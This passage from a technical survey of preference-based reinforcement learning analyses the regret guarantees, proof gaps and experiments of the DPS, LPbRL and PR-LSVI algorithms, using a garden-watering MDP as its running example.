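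The beliefs about transitions are simple because the learner observes every change of state. Each state-action pair has its own Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities, with one parameter per possible next state. Each transition adds 1 to the matching parameter. In the garden, suppose both parameters for watering a dry bed start at 1, and the bed turns damp in 9 of 10 attempts. The parameters become 10 for damp and 2 for dry, and the sampled chance of a damp bed averages 0.83 with a standard deviation of 0.10. After 900 successes in 1,000 attempts, it averages 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.01.

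The beliefs about rewards come from Bayesian linear regression on differences in visit counts. Write x for the second trajectory's visit counts minus the first's, and y = 1/2 if the person prefers the second trajectory and −1/2 otherwise. DPS assumes a linear link function, under which the expected value of y is x·r for a vector r of SA rewards. The estimate and the distribution of the draws are

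r̂ = M⁻¹ Σ yₜxₜ, with M = λI + Σ xₜxₜᵀ,

r̃ ~ Normal(r̂, β²M⁻¹).

The factor β is a confidence radius like the one in the previous section, and it grows slowly with the number of rounds.

Suppose the garden machine's first comparison is between waiting twice over a dry bed, with counts (2, 0, 0, 0), and watering the dry bed and then waiting over the damp one, with counts (0, 1, 1, 0). The person prefers the second trajectory, so x = (−2, 1, 1, 0), and with λ = 1 the estimate is (−0.14, 0.07, 0.07, 0). With β = 1, the variance of the reward for waiting over a dry bed falls from 1 to 0.43. The variance for watering a damp bed, which neither trajectory included, stays at 1. If the bed is damp at the last step of the next episode, the sampled policy waters it with probability 0.48, so the machine is almost as likely to try this untested action as to wait, as it did in the preferred trajectory.

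DPS draws both competitors from the same beliefs, an idea from Self-Sparring, a 2017 algorithm for comparing single actions. DPS needs no separate rule for choosing an informative opponent, because two draws usually lead to different policies while the learner is unsure.

### Why the sampled policies converge

The regret proof begins by showing that both policies converge to the best one. To learn the transitions, the learner only needs to visit every reachable state-action pair infinitely often. Suppose it stopped visiting some pair. No new comparison would then involve that pair, so its sampled reward would keep varying. In every round, with at least some fixed positive probability, this reward would be large enough relative to the others for value iteration to produce a policy that seeks out the pair. The learner would therefore eventually visit it again, a contradiction.

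The argument for the rewards is similar. Suppose the draws stayed widely spread in some direction v of the reward space. With a fixed positive probability, one draw would then point mostly along v and the other mostly along −v. The two policies would be optimal for roughly opposite rewards, so their visit counts would tend to differ along v, and M would grow in that direction. Novoseller and colleagues show that M grows at least linearly in the number of rounds in this case, while β² grows only logarithmically, so the spread must shrink.

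The proof ignores changes to the rewards that shift every policy's value by the same amount, such as adding a constant to every reward, since they don't affect which policy is best. A tabular MDP has only finitely many deterministic policies, so convergence of the rewards and transitions implies that the probability of playing a suboptimal policy tends to zero.

The proof does not show how fast any of this happens, because it bounds the error in a state-action pair's transition probabilities after a given number of visits but not the number of rounds needed to collect those visits.

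### The information ratio and the regret bound

To get from convergence to a rate, Novoseller and colleagues adapt an argument that Russo and Van Roy published in 2016 for learners that observe rewards. It compares what a round costs with what it teaches. The information ratio of a round is

Γ = (expected shortfall)² / (information gained about which policy is best).

A small ratio means that the learner loses much reward only when it also learns a lot. The learner cannot gain more information in total than it lacked at the start. A deterministic policy picks one of A actions for each of S states at each of H steps, so there are A^(SH) policies, and the initial uncertainty is at most SH log A. If the ratio never exceeds some limit Γ̄, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

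regret over T rounds ≤ √(Γ̄ × SH log A × T).

The proof first applies this to one of the two policies, with an opponent drawn from a fixed distribution. With a linear link, the opponent's reward cancels, so the shortfall of the learner's policy equals how much the expected answer would improve if the learner played the best policy instead.

The bound of SA/2 on the ratio Γ comes from a matrix B with one row and one column per policy. The entry for policies j and k is the change in the expected answer for policy j if the learner learned that policy k was best, weighted by the square root of the product of the two policies' probabilities of being best. Posterior sampling plays each policy with the probability that it is best, so the diagonal of B sums to the expected shortfall. The information gained is at least twice the sum of the squared entries. For any square matrix, the square of the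 diagonal's sum is at most the rank times the sum of the squared entries, so Γ ≤ rank(B)/2.

With known transitions and a linear link, each entry of B is the inner product of two vectors of length SA, the change in expected rewards and the difference in expected visit counts between policy j and the opponent. B therefore has rank at most SA, however many policies there are. An MDP with 6 states, 2 actions and 50 steps has 2³⁰⁰ deterministic policies, but the ratio is at most 6.

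This step is also why the proof needs a linear link. Under the BTL model, the expected answer is a nonlinear function of the difference in total reward, so it depends on the whole distribution of a policy's visit counts and not just on their average. The entries then no longer split into two short vectors, so the theorem does not cover the BTL model.

In DPS the opponent is not fixed, since it also learns. But its policy converges to the best one, and Novoseller and colleagues argue by continuity that the limit of SA/2 still holds eventually. The same reasoning applies to both policies, and adding their regrets gives the final result: with probability 1 − δ, the Bayesian regret has an asymptotic rate of

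S√(2AT log A), with T counted in steps.

The paper defines regret with 2H steps per round, but its proof counts only the H steps of one policy. Converting to rounds with the proof's count of H steps gives a rate of S√(2AHT log A) over T rounds.

The units also differ, because the paper absorbs the slope of the link function into the rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, total rewards can differ by up to H, so the slope can be at most 1/(2H), or some probabilities would exceed 1. In the original units, the rate is therefore at least 2H × S√(2AHT log A), which is about 19√T for the garden. Ignoring logarithms, the rate has the same order in S, A, H and T as the bound of Osband and colleagues for PSRL, but the PSRL bound holds after any number of episodes and includes the regret from learning the transitions.

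The DPS rate is asymptotic because the rank argument requires known transitions and the two-sided argument requires an opponent that has already converged. With known transitions and a fixed opponent, the bound holds at any time. Novoseller and colleagues consider it reasonable to analyze the transitions only in the limit, since the learner observes them directly and should learn them much faster than the rewards.

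### Why the standard bandit argument fails

The information ratio was not the obvious tool. Most proofs for linear bandits, where the learner makes single choices and observes a reward that is linear in their features, instead add up the learner's squared uncertainty about each choice it makes:

Σ xₜᵀM⁻¹xₜ, where M contains the choices before round t.

This sum grows only logarithmically, because whenever the learner makes a choice with high uncertainty, M grows in the direction of that choice, which reduces the uncertainty in that direction the next time.

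With comparisons, M grows only in the direction of the difference between the two trajectories. Novoseller and colleagues give the example of a deterministic MDP, where a learner that does well produces two identical trajectories in nearly every round, so M stops growing. The uncertainty about each trajectory's own reward then stays the same, and the sum grows in proportion to T even though the learner makes almost no mistakes.

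The problem occurs in every tabular MDP, not only deterministic ones. Comparisons give no information about the direction (1, …, 1), so M stays at λ in that direction and each trajectory adds at least H²/(λSA) to the sum in every round. Pacchiano and colleagues later based their regret proof on differences between policies, which avoids this problem.

### Gaps in the proof

The doctoral thesis *Online Learning from Human Feedback with Applications to Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (Novoseller, 2021) points out that the information argument works only if the learner draws from its exact posterior, the distribution that follows from its prior and the data by Bayes' rule. The published theorem does not meet this condition. The factor β keeps growing, which adds new uncertainty in every round, so the total information gained need not be finite. Even without β, a normal distribution is not the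 exact posterior for answers that take only two values. The published proof is therefore inconsistent, because it uses β to show convergence and then bounds regret with an argument that requires the exact posterior.

The continuity arguments have a gap too. As the learner converges, both the expected shortfall and the information gained tend to zero, so showing that each is close to its value in a simpler problem does not show that their ratio is close to the ratio in that problem.

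The thesis proves convergence for the logistic link as well as the linear one, but its regret result covers only known transitions and assumes an upper bound on an information ratio that counts the shortfalls of both policies. Novoseller conjectures such a bound from simulations. The estimated ratio stayed well below SA in all 600 runs with Gaussian feedback and all 80 runs with comparisons. If SA were a true upper bound, regret would be at most S√(AHT log A) after any number of rounds, in the paper's units. However, the simulated MDPs were tiny, including one with 3 states, 2 actions and 4 steps.

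Later algorithms have firmer guarantees. Wu and Sun's PbTS has a Bayesian regret bound that holds for any number of rounds, and PSPL has a Bayesian bound on how far the single policy it outputs falls short of optimal.

### Experiments

Novoseller and colleagues tested DPS in three simulated environments, with 100 runs of each algorithm.

| Environment | States | Actions | Steps per episode | Main difficulty |
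|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 6 | 2 | 50 | A small reward nearby distracts from a large one far away |
| Random MDPs | 10 | 5 | 50 | Few transitions are likely and few rewards are large |
| Mountain Car | 100 | 3 | up to 500 | A weak car must swing back and forth to climb a hill |

A program simulated preferences by comparing the total rewards of the two trajectories, with varying amounts of noise. DPS received only these preferences and the state transitions. The experiments compared it with EPMC, an earlier preference-based algorithm that explores by taking random actions with some probability, and with PSRL, which received the true reward at every step. PSRL's performance therefore indicates how well a preference-based learner could do at best.

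DPS clearly outperformed EPMC and was competitive with PSRL. The researchers tuned DPS only on nearly noiseless answers but tuned EPMC separately for each level of noise, so the tuning did not favour DPS. DPS also did well in Mountain Car, where episodes end when the car reaches the top, although the theorem assumes episodes of fixed length. In RiverSwim, most versions of DPS did better with moderate noise than with almost none. Once the learner had found the small reward, nearly perfect answers made that reward harder to abandon.

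The linear-regression version in these experiments differs slightly from the one in the theorem. Novoseller and colleagues left out the factor β because it makes the learner explore too much. This removes one obstacle to an exact posterior, but the convergence proof for the rewards depends on β.

### Gaussian-process credit assignment

Besides linear regression, Novoseller and colleagues tried two other methods for credit assignment, the problem of working out which state-action pairs explain an answer. Both use a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal, with covariances set by a kernel. If the kernel treats similar moisture levels as similar inputs, a win for a trajectory that waters the garden at moisture 0.3 also raises the estimated reward of watering at 0.4.

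*Gaussian-process regression* gives each winning trajectory the label 1/2 and each losing one −1/2, and treats these labels as noisy measurements of total reward. Let each row of the matrix Z contain the visit counts of one trajectory, let K contain the kernel values for all pairs of state-action pairs, and let y contain the labels. If the prior mean is zero, the estimated rewards are

KZᵀ(ZKZᵀ + σ²I)⁻¹y,

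where σ² is the assumed noise. This works because a trajectory's total reward is a sum of normal variables and is therefore normal too. But the labels are crude. A trajectory that loses to an excellent opponent gets the same label as one that loses to a poor opponent.

The *Gaussian-process preference model* avoids this by using a link function to convert the difference in total reward into a probability for each answer. The posterior has no simple formula, so DPS approximates it with a normal distribution centred on the most probable rewards, whose spread depends on how sharply the posterior peaks there. An adjustable multiplier on the covariance controls how much the learner explores. If the kernel treats all state-action pairs as unrelated, this is a Bayesian version of the logistic regression from the previous section.

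Novoseller and colleagues proved a regret theorem for one method, but the Gaussian-process methods, for which they had no complete regret analysis, often performed best.

This is weaker evidence for kernels than it seems, because most of the experiments did not use similarity between states. In RiverSwim and the random MDPs, Gaussian-process regression used a kernel with a length-scale of zero, so it treated no two distinct states as similar. Many of the experiments with the preference model used its special case of logistic regression, which also ignores similarity. Any advantage in those cases came from a different treatment of the answers or from tuning. In Mountain Car, however, the best setting for Gaussian-process regression shared evidence between nearby positions and velocities.

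The thesis also reports experiments with people, in which Novoseller and collaborators used comparisons to tune the gait of a walking exoskeleton. In the largest version, the algorithm adjusted six gait features, such as step length and pelvis roll, over 30 trials per person. Participants could also suggest improvements. Each trial tested a single gait, so the algorithm did not have to learn transitions or plan episodes.

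Novoseller and colleagues conjecture that their proof could extend to other credit assignment methods whose estimates converge, and they suggest kernelised inputs as future work to reduce the data needed. But the proof relies on the finite table in several places. The initial uncertainty is at most SH log A only if the number of policies is finite, and the bound on the information ratio is proportional to the number of state-action pairs. With infinitely many states and a kernel of infinite dimension, neither quantity gives a finite bound.

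The experiments also used kernels only for the rewards. They modeled the transitions with a table of Dirichlet distributions, which for Mountain Car has 300 rows of 100 probabilities each. A kernel MDP with continuous states has no such table, so a kernel version of DPS would need a new transition model and a new proof.

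## Eliminating policies with linear trajectory scores

The regret guarantee for DPS is asymptotic, but LPbRL (Logistic Preference-based Reinforcement Learning), the algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues, has regret bounds that hold after a finite number of rounds. It uses policy elimination rather than random selection. It keeps every policy that could still be the best given the comparisons so far, and drops a policy once another clearly beats it. The published version of the paper lists Saha as first author, so later work usually cites it as "Saha et al. (2023)".

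### Scores that depend on the whole trajectory

LPbRL uses the BTL model with a score φ(τ)·w for each trajectory, where φ(τ) is a vector of d known features and w is a vector of unknown weights. φ(τ) can describe the trajectory as a whole and, unlike in the earlier sections, need not be a sum over steps.

For example, suppose the owner of the garden bed wants the machine to water exactly once per episode. We keep the four visit counts as features, with their old rewards as weights, and add a fifth feature with weight 0.5, which is 1 if the machine watered exactly once and 0 otherwise. If the bed is dry at the last step and the machine has already watered, waiting earns 0.2 + 0.5 and watering earns nothing. If it has not watered yet, waiting earns 0.2 and watering earns 0.5. The best action for a given state and step therefore depends on what happened earlier, even though the score is linear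 in φ(τ).

There are far more history-dependent policies. With 10 states and 10 steps, a policy that depends only on the current state and step specifies 100 choices, while a history-dependent policy specifies a choice for each of about 11 billion sequences of states.

If φ(τ) is a sum over steps, the best policy for LPbRL's objective doesn't need to depend on history. The learner studied by Chatterji and colleagues instead maximises the probability of a "good" label. This probability is a logistic function of the score, so how much an extra point raises it depends on the points already earned. The best policy may therefore depend on history even when the features are a sum over steps.

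### Eliminating policies when the transitions are known

A learner that knows the transition probabilities can calculate the expected features φ(π) of any policy π. Each policy then becomes a point in d-dimensional space with value φ(π)·w, and the learner needs nothing else from the MDP to compare policies. Each round has four steps:

1. The learner estimates the weights from past comparisons by regularised maximum likelihood. Call the estimate ŵ.
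2. It keeps a policy π if, for every other policy π′, (φ(π) − φ(π′))·ŵ + γ‖φ(π) − φ(π′)‖ ≥ 0.
3. From the policies it has kept, it picks the pair π₁, π₂ with the largest ‖φ(π₁) − φ(π₂)‖.
4. It runs both policies, receives one comparison and updates its data.

The norm ‖x‖ = √(xᵀV̄⁻¹x) measures uncertainty. The matrix V̄ starts at κλI, and each round adds xxᵀ, where x is the difference in expected features between the two policies played. The multiplier γ comes mainly from the radius of the confidence ellipsoid. Step 2 therefore removes π only if another policy's estimated value exceeds π's by more than estimation error could explain. The learner repeats the test on all policies in every round, so a removed policy can come back.

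In the garden with the original four features, V̄ equal to the identity matrix and a dry bed at the start, the uncertainties about some pairs are:

| Pair of policies | Before any comparison | After one comparison of the first pair |
|---|---|---|
| Always wait; water, then water again only if the bed is still dry | 2.45 | 0.93 |
| Always wait; always water | 2.45 | 1.47 |
| Always wait; water, then wait (the best policy) | 2.33 | 0.88 |

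At the start, the learner is equally uncertain about the first two pairs. If it compares the first pair, its uncertainty about the third falls nearly as much as its uncertainty about the first, because the two differences point in almost the same direction. More uncertainty remains about the second pair, which involves watering a damp bed, something neither policy in the first pair does. The learner therefore picks the second pair next.

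### Why the best policy survives

Under the true weights w, the best policy π* is at least as good as any other policy π, so (φ(π*) − φ(π))·w ≥ 0. With high probability, replacing w with ŵ changes the left side by at most γ‖φ(π*) − φ(π)‖. Adding that amount to the left side with ŵ gives the inequality in step 2, so π* passes the test in every round and is never eliminated.

The proof has to deal with one complication. The learner plans with expected features, but the person sees two actual trajectories, which may differ from the average. The accuracy of ŵ depends on a matrix V built from the observed differences, while the test uses V̄. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

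V̄ ≤ 2V + 84B² d log((1 + 2T)/δ) I,

where B bounds the norm of φ(τ). In other words, the observed differences are at least about half as informative as the expected ones, apart from a fixed correction. Randomness in the trajectories only adds variation, so it doesn't reduce the information on average. The correction adds a second term to γ:

α = 20BW√(d log(T(1 + 2T)/δ)), where W bounds the norm of the weights.

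The proof covers all directions at once with a finite grid of up to (1 + 2T)^d directions. This step does not carry over to kernels as written, because no finite grid approximates every direction in an infinite-dimensional space.

### Why regret is of order d√T

The bound on regret combines the test with the choice of the pair:

1. Since π₁ passed the test against π*, its estimated value is at most γ‖φ(π*) − φ(π₁)‖ below that of π*. The estimate of this gap can be wrong by the same amount, so the true shortfall is at most 2γ‖φ(π*) − φ(π₁)‖. The same holds for π₂.
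2. The best policy also survived, so the learner could have picked π* and π₁ as its pair. It picked the pair with the largest uncertainty, so ‖φ(π*) − φ(π₁)‖ ≤ ‖φ(π₁) − φ(π₂)‖. The average shortfall of the two policies is therefore at most 2γ‖φ(π₁) − φ(π₂)‖.
3. Each comparison makes V̄ larger in the direction of the pair's difference. The squares of these uncertainties therefore add up to at most about 2d log(1 + TB/d) over T rounds, and by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality the uncertainties themselves add up to about √(dT).

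Since γ is of order √d, regret is of order d√T. The bound contains only differences between policies, and V̄ grows in the directions of those differences, so the proof avoids the problem that comparisons cause for the standard bandit argument. If even the most different surviving policies have the same expected features, every surviving policy is as good as π*.

In full, Theorem 1 says that if δ ≤ 1/e and λ ≥ B/κ, then with probability at least 1 − δ regret is at most

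(4κβ + 2α) √(2Td log(1 + TB/(κd))),

where β is the quantity in the confidence radius from the section on estimating rewards. The constants need a small correction. The survival proof uses γ = 4κβ + α, but the algorithm and the theorem use 2κβ + α, so the κ term should be up to twice as large. This does not affect the order.

The dependence on κ matters more. A remark after the theorem gives a bound with a factor of √κ, but β contains a term of order √d, so the theorem's formula contains κd√T. At H = 10, κ is 22,028 and √κ is about 148.

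Even without κ, the constants are large. In the garden, B = 2, W can be as small as 1.18, and always waiting is 0.52 worse than the best policy. With T = 2 million and δ = 0.05, α is about 540. To remove the policy of always waiting, the learner must reduce its uncertainty to about 0.52/540, which takes roughly a million comparisons. The paper has no experiments, so it provides no evidence on how LPbRL behaves with a smaller γ.

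### Unknown transitions

When the learner doesn't know the transitions, it estimates them by counting. It calculates expected features from these estimates, which adds an error for policies that use rarely visited state-action pairs. Pacchiano and colleagues bound this error with a bonus from Chatterji and colleagues:

ξ(s, a) = min(2η, 4η√(U/N(s, a))), with U = H log(SA) + log(6 log N(s, a)/δ).

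N(s, a) counts the visits to the pair, and η bounds the size of the score. The proof replaces the true transitions with the estimated ones, one step at a time, and bounds the change at each step. When scores can depend on the whole trajectory, the value of reaching a state depends on the history before it. The bound must therefore hold for up to (SA)^H histories, which is why U contains H log(SA). With 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and δ = 0.05, the bonus stays at its maximum of 2η until the learner has visited the pair about 180 times.

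Let B̂(π) be the expected sum of the bonuses along a trajectory of π, calculated with the estimated transitions. The known-transition algorithm changes in three ways:

- The survival test adds B̂(π) + B̂(π′) to the left-hand side, so the learner does not remove a policy merely because its transition estimates are poor.
- The chosen pair maximises γ‖φ(π₁) − φ(π₂)‖ + 2B̂(π₁) + 2B̂(π₂). The learner may therefore play two policies with similar features if both lead to poorly explored states.
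- γ increases with the bonuses from past rounds, because the learner calculated the features in those rounds with less accurate estimates.

The regret bound depends on the number of states and actions because the proof sums the bonuses over visits to state-action pairs. A pair's first n visits contribute 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n, which is at most 2√n. Each policy makes HT visits in T rounds, spread over SA pairs, so the total is at most 2√(SAHT), times √U and other factors. When the proof covers all policies at once, U contains a term of order H and another of order S, which is why the theorem has two transition terms.

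Theorem 2 says that, with probability at least 1 − 15δ and for all T at once, regret is at most of order

κd√T + H^(3/2)√(SAdTH) + HS√(AdTH),

ignoring logarithmic factors. It also treats the norm bounds B and W as constants. The transition terms are √(dH) times those in the bound of Chatterji and colleagues for labels. The factor of √d appears because LPbRL measures uncertainty with features calculated from estimated transitions, so errors in the transitions also increase γ. Chatterji and colleagues use the features of the observed trajectories instead.

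This result assumes linear scores but tabular transitions. The features describe how good a trajectory is but not which state comes next, so the learner has to count visits to each state-action pair separately. If the moisture level of the garden bed is a continuous number, the machine may never encounter the same level twice. Almost every bonus then stays at its maximum, and with infinitely many states the bound is infinite. A linear MDP avoids this problem, but LPbRL doesn't assume linear transitions.

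The proof also has a gap in how it counts policies. Pacchiano and colleagues allow all history-dependent policies, but parts of the proof divide δ by A^S, which is the number of policies that always take the same action in the same state. The logarithm of the number of policies enters the bonus. In the example with 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, this logarithm is 16 for policies that depend only on the current state, 161 for policies that also depend on the step, and about 18 billion for policies that remember past states. The gap can probably be closed with a version of the inequality from Chatterji and colleagues. It holds for all policies at once because it approximates the possible values of the next state with a grid instead of counting policies. This adds a term proportional to S, up to logarithms.

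### The bounds in the abstract

The abstract gives different bounds from the theorems, and Pacchiano and colleagues kept both in the published version.

| Transitions | Abstract | Theorem, ignoring logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Known | SHd log(T/δ)√T | (κ + BW)d√T |
| Unknown | (√d + H² + S)√(dT) + √(SATH) | κd√T + H^(3/2)√(SAdTH) + HS√(AdTH) |

For known transitions, the abstract's bound has a factor S, while Theorem 1 does not depend on the number of states. This S is probably the bound on the weights, which the main text calls W and the appendix calls S, since the paper writes the number of states as |S|. The abstract's factor H probably comes from B, since the features of a trajectory can grow in proportion to its length. If so, the abstract's first bound matches the BW term of the theorem but leaves out κ.

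The difference between the abstract's bound and Theorem 2's is harder to explain when transitions are unknown. With 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps again, and visit counts as features, d = 50. The abstract's bound is about 850√T. In Theorem 2, the two transition terms total 10,000√T, and the first term is 50κ√T, or about 1.1 million √T for κ = 22,028. Since rewards are between 0 and 1, regret can never exceed 10T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the theorem improves on this limit only after about 12 billion rounds, or after a million without the κ term. Comparisons with other algorithms should use the theorems' bounds, because only the theorems have proofs.

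### The computational objection

Wu and Sun consider LPbRL intractable even for tabular MDPs. With 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, there are 5¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁶⁹, deterministic policies that depend only on the current state and step, so the learner cannot list them all to find those that have not been eliminated. History-dependent policies make the problem worse. Wu and Sun also note that it is unclear how to find the best policy efficiently even for a single known score function of this kind.

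If the features are a sum over steps, value iteration can find the best policy for given weights, but it cannot find the pair of policies that LPbRL needs, because the uncertainty is not a sum over steps. Suppose that in some direction the first step contributes 0.5 to the difference between two policies, and the last step can contribute 0.3 or −0.3. The squared difference is 0.64 with 0.3 and 0.04 with −0.3, so 0.3 is better. If the first step contributes −0.5 instead, −0.3 is better. The best last action therefore depends on the earlier actions, but value iteration chooses the last action first. It also depends on the other policy in the pair, which the learner is choosing at the same time.

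Estimating the weights can be hard as well. LPbRL corrects the estimate when its norm is too large, and Chatterji and colleagues point out that this correction is a non-convex problem and may be intractable. They avoid it by using a confidence bound for the uncorrected estimate, but the radius of that bound grows like d³ instead of √d.

Learning from feedback on whole trajectories can still be computationally tractable. Efroni and colleagues' tractable algorithm, for example, plans with a randomly drawn reward estimate and uses optimism only for the transitions. Chatterji and colleagues also give an efficient version of their algorithm for labels. It replaces the uncertainty about a trajectory with a sum of uncertainties about its steps, which makes approximate dynamic programming possible. To justify this, they assume that the features are a sum over steps, that features from different steps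 are orthogonal, and that some policy can explore every direction in feature space. The learner must also follow a separate exploration policy with probability 1/t^(1/3) in episode t, which raises regret from order √T to order T^(2/3). Wu and Sun consider the exploration assumption restrictive because it can fail even in tabular MDPs.

Theorems 1 and 2 still hold, because they concern how much data is enough, not how to compute the policies. For known transitions, the bound is close to the best possible in d and T. Pacchiano and colleagues cite a lower bound of order d√T for linear bandits and a known reduction from ordinary rewards to comparisons, so even a learner with unlimited computing power could not do much better. The lower bound does not include κ, however, so the factor of κ in Theorem 1 may not be necessary.

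Wu and Sun make the same computational objection to PbOP, an algorithm by Chen and colleagues for more general model classes. They do not prove that every algorithm with such low regret must be slow. Their own algorithm for linear MDPs, PR-LSVI, runs in polynomial time under the BTL model when the number of actions is finite, but the main term of its regret bound grows with d³ instead of d.

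## Randomised value iteration in linear MDPs

PR-LSVI (preference-based and randomised least-squares value iteration), Wu and Sun's algorithm for linear MDPs, adds random noise to its estimates and then plans by ordinary value iteration, whereas LPbRL searches a set of policies. PR-LSVI has both polynomial running time and sublinear worst-case regret, which no earlier preference-based algorithm had achieved together, even for tabular MDPs.

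### The algorithm step by step

Each round of PR-LSVI goes like this:

1. The learner fits the reward weights to all past answers by maximum likelihood, among vectors of norm at most B. Call the result θ̂.
2. It draws noisy reward weights θ̄ ~ Normal(θ̂, σ_r²M⁻¹), where M = λI + Σ xₜxₜᵀ and x is the difference between two trajectories' summed features.
3. It works backwards from the last step to estimate how much value follows each state-action pair. At step h, it fits weights ŵₕ by regularised least squares, so that the features of past pairs predict the value of the state that came next. It then draws w̄ₕ ~ Normal(ŵₕ, σ_P²Mₕ⁻¹), where Mₕ is λI plus the sum of φφᵀ over the pairs visited at step h.
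4. It sets Q(s, a) = φ(s, a)·θ̄ + φ(s, a)·w̄ₕ. If it has too little data on a pair, it replaces the second term with H − h, the most reward that can follow step h.
5. It forms a new policy that picks the action with the largest Q in every state. It runs this policy and the previous round's policy for one episode each.
6. It asks for a comparison only if two independent draws of the reward weights would differ by more than ε, on average, about the gap in total reward between the two trajectories.
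7. It updates M if it asked for a comparison, and updates every Mₕ in any case.

Step 3 relies on the defining property of linear MDPs, that the expected value of the next state is linear in the features. In the garden, suppose the machine has watered a dry bed at the first step of 10 episodes, and the bed turned damp in 9 of them. With one step left, a damp bed is worth 1 and a dry one 0.2, so the next-state values add up to 9.2. With one-hot features and λ = 1, the estimate is 9.2/11 = 0.84, below the true value of 0.92 because λ pulls it towards zero. The standard deviation of the noise is σ_P/√11 here, and it shrinks as the machine repeats the action.

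The learner wastes some data, since the regression uses only the new policy's trajectories, although the learner sees the transitions in both.

### Why noise works where a bonus fails

An optimistic learner would add a bonus to each policy for the uncertainty about its reward. With comparisons, that uncertainty concerns the summed features of whole trajectories:

‖φ(τ)‖ = √(φ(τ)ᵀM⁻¹φ(τ)).

Value iteration cannot maximise this kind of bonus because the best last action depends on the earlier ones. It cannot find LPbRL's pair of policies for the same reason.

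PR-LSVI draws a single noise vector ξ and adds it to the reward weights. The noise in a trajectory's total reward is then

φ(τ)·ξ = φ(s₁, a₁)·ξ + … + φ(s_H, a_H)·ξ,

which is a sum over steps. Each draw is therefore an ordinary reward function, and value iteration can plan for it. In the example from the previous section, the last step could contribute 0.3 or −0.3 in some direction. If ξ is positive in that direction, 0.3 is better whatever happened earlier, and if ξ is negative, −0.3 is better. The standard deviation of φ(τ)·ξ is σ_r‖φ(τ)‖, so the noise is largest for the trajectories that would have received the largest bonus.

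The noise has to be correlated across state-action pairs for this to work. In the garden comparison that illustrated DPS, with x = (−2, 1, 1, 0) and λ = σ_r = 1, the noise in the four rewards has variances of 0.43, 0.86, 0.86 and 1. If the four were independent, the noise in the difference between the two trajectories would have a variance of 3.43. Because they are correlated, it is 0.86, down from 6 before the comparison. The comparison leaves the learner unsure of each reward but much surer of the difference.

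DPS and the tractable algorithm of Efroni and colleagues also plan with randomly drawn rewards, but only in tabular MDPs. PR-LSVI extends the idea to comparisons in linear MDPs, where it must also add noise to its estimates of future value.

### Truncating uncertain values

When data are scarce, planning with fitted values can produce errors that grow exponentially as value iteration moves back through the episode. Cassel and colleagues attribute this to the least-squares weights, which correspond to transition "probabilities" that may be negative or add up to more than 1.

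Learners that observe every reward usually clip each value to the range from 0 to H. In PR-LSVI, however, clipping a value near H would cut off upward noise but not downward noise, so the noise would no longer average to zero.

Wu and Sun borrow a different rule from Zanette and colleagues, who analysed randomised value iteration with observed rewards in 2020. It depends on the uncertainty about a pair, √(φᵀMₕ⁻¹φ), and has two thresholds, α_L and α_U = 2α_L:

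- Below α_L, the learner uses its noisy estimate of the future value.
- Above α_U, it uses H − h.
- Between the two, it mixes the estimate and H − h, so the value changes continuously.

The uncertainty depends on past visits, not on the current round's noise, so the rule doesn't favour noise of either sign. The value H − h also makes poorly known pairs look attractive.

Cassel and colleagues keep clipping but use a much wider range that is symmetric around zero, which also avoids the bias.

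The truncation rule makes the best action harder to find. The learner can calculate Q for each action if there are finitely many, but otherwise it has to maximise a function that in places multiplies a linear term by the square root of a quadratic one. *Randomized Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation* (2021) criticises Zanette and colleagues' algorithm for this reason.

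### Optimism with constant probability

A learner that underestimates the best policy in every round may never try it, so the regret proof needs the noise to make the learner optimistic often enough. Since comparisons reveal only differences in reward, Wu and Sun call the learner optimistic when the new policy's estimated advantage over the previous one is at least as large as the best policy's true advantage over that same previous policy.

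The argument below ignores truncation. Let x now be the difference in expected features between the best policy and the previous one.

1. The estimated reward weights misjudge the best policy's advantage by at most e‖x‖, where e is the radius of the confidence set.
2. The reward noise changes the estimated advantage by x·ξ, which is normal with standard deviation σ_r‖x‖. The algorithm sets σ_r = e, so the noise outweighs the error whenever it is at least one standard deviation above zero. This happens with probability 0.159.
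3. The same reasoning applies to future values. Their noise is independent of the reward noise and outweighs their error with probability at least 0.159.
4. Both happen together with probability at least 0.159², or about 2.5%.

Point 2 needs an opponent chosen before the learner draws the noise. The previous round's policy meets this condition, so x is fixed when the learner draws ξ, and x·ξ is normal. If the learner ran the new policy against itself, the noise would affect both sides equally. With known transitions, the estimated advantage would then be zero, and the learner could be optimistic only if its policy was already the best. An independent second draw, as in DPS, would also meet the condition, but the learner would have to plan twice per round. A fixed opponent would meet it too, but unless that opponent were optimal, its shortfall would add the same regret every round.

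A 2.5% chance of an optimistic draw is enough for sublinear regret. In a round without optimism, the learner's estimate falls short of the optimal value by at most the gap between an optimistic draw and the most pessimistic draw that the confidence bounds allow. This gap shrinks as data accumulate. The proof bounds the gap's average over optimistic draws by 1/0.025 = 40 times its average over all draws.

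Cassel and colleagues avoid this factor for learners that observe each episode's total reward. Their learner makes several independent draws, plans for each, and follows the policy with the highest estimated value. Each draw is optimistic with probability at least 1/9, so with 125 draws the chance that none is optimistic is below one in a million. With comparisons, the learner would presumably have to rank the draws by their estimated advantage over the opponent.

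### The regret bound

Theorem 4.2 assumes features scaled so that the summed features of every trajectory have norm at most 1. Let B bound the norm of the reward weights on this scale, and let γ = √(κ + B²). Ignoring constants and logarithms, Wu and Sun prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

regret ≤ ε√d T + d³H^(5/2)γ√T + d^(17/2)H^(11/2)γ³,

number of comparisons ≤ d⁴γ⁴/ε².

| Term in the regret bound | Source |
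|---|---|
| ε√d T | Rounds in which the learner does not ask for a comparison |
| d³H^(5/2)γ√T | Estimation error and noise, mostly in the future values |
| d^(17/2)H^(11/2)γ³ | Steps at which the learner truncates the future value |

The middle term contains γ, even though the learner observes the transitions directly, because the regression in step 3 predicts values that include the noisy rewards, and the reward noise grows with γ. The learner must therefore also add more noise to its future values when comparisons are harder.

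The last term doesn't grow with T, apart from logarithmic factors. It is the maximum number of truncated steps, d⁶H⁴γ², multiplied by the amount each one adds to the bound in the proof, d^(5/2)H^(3/2)γ.

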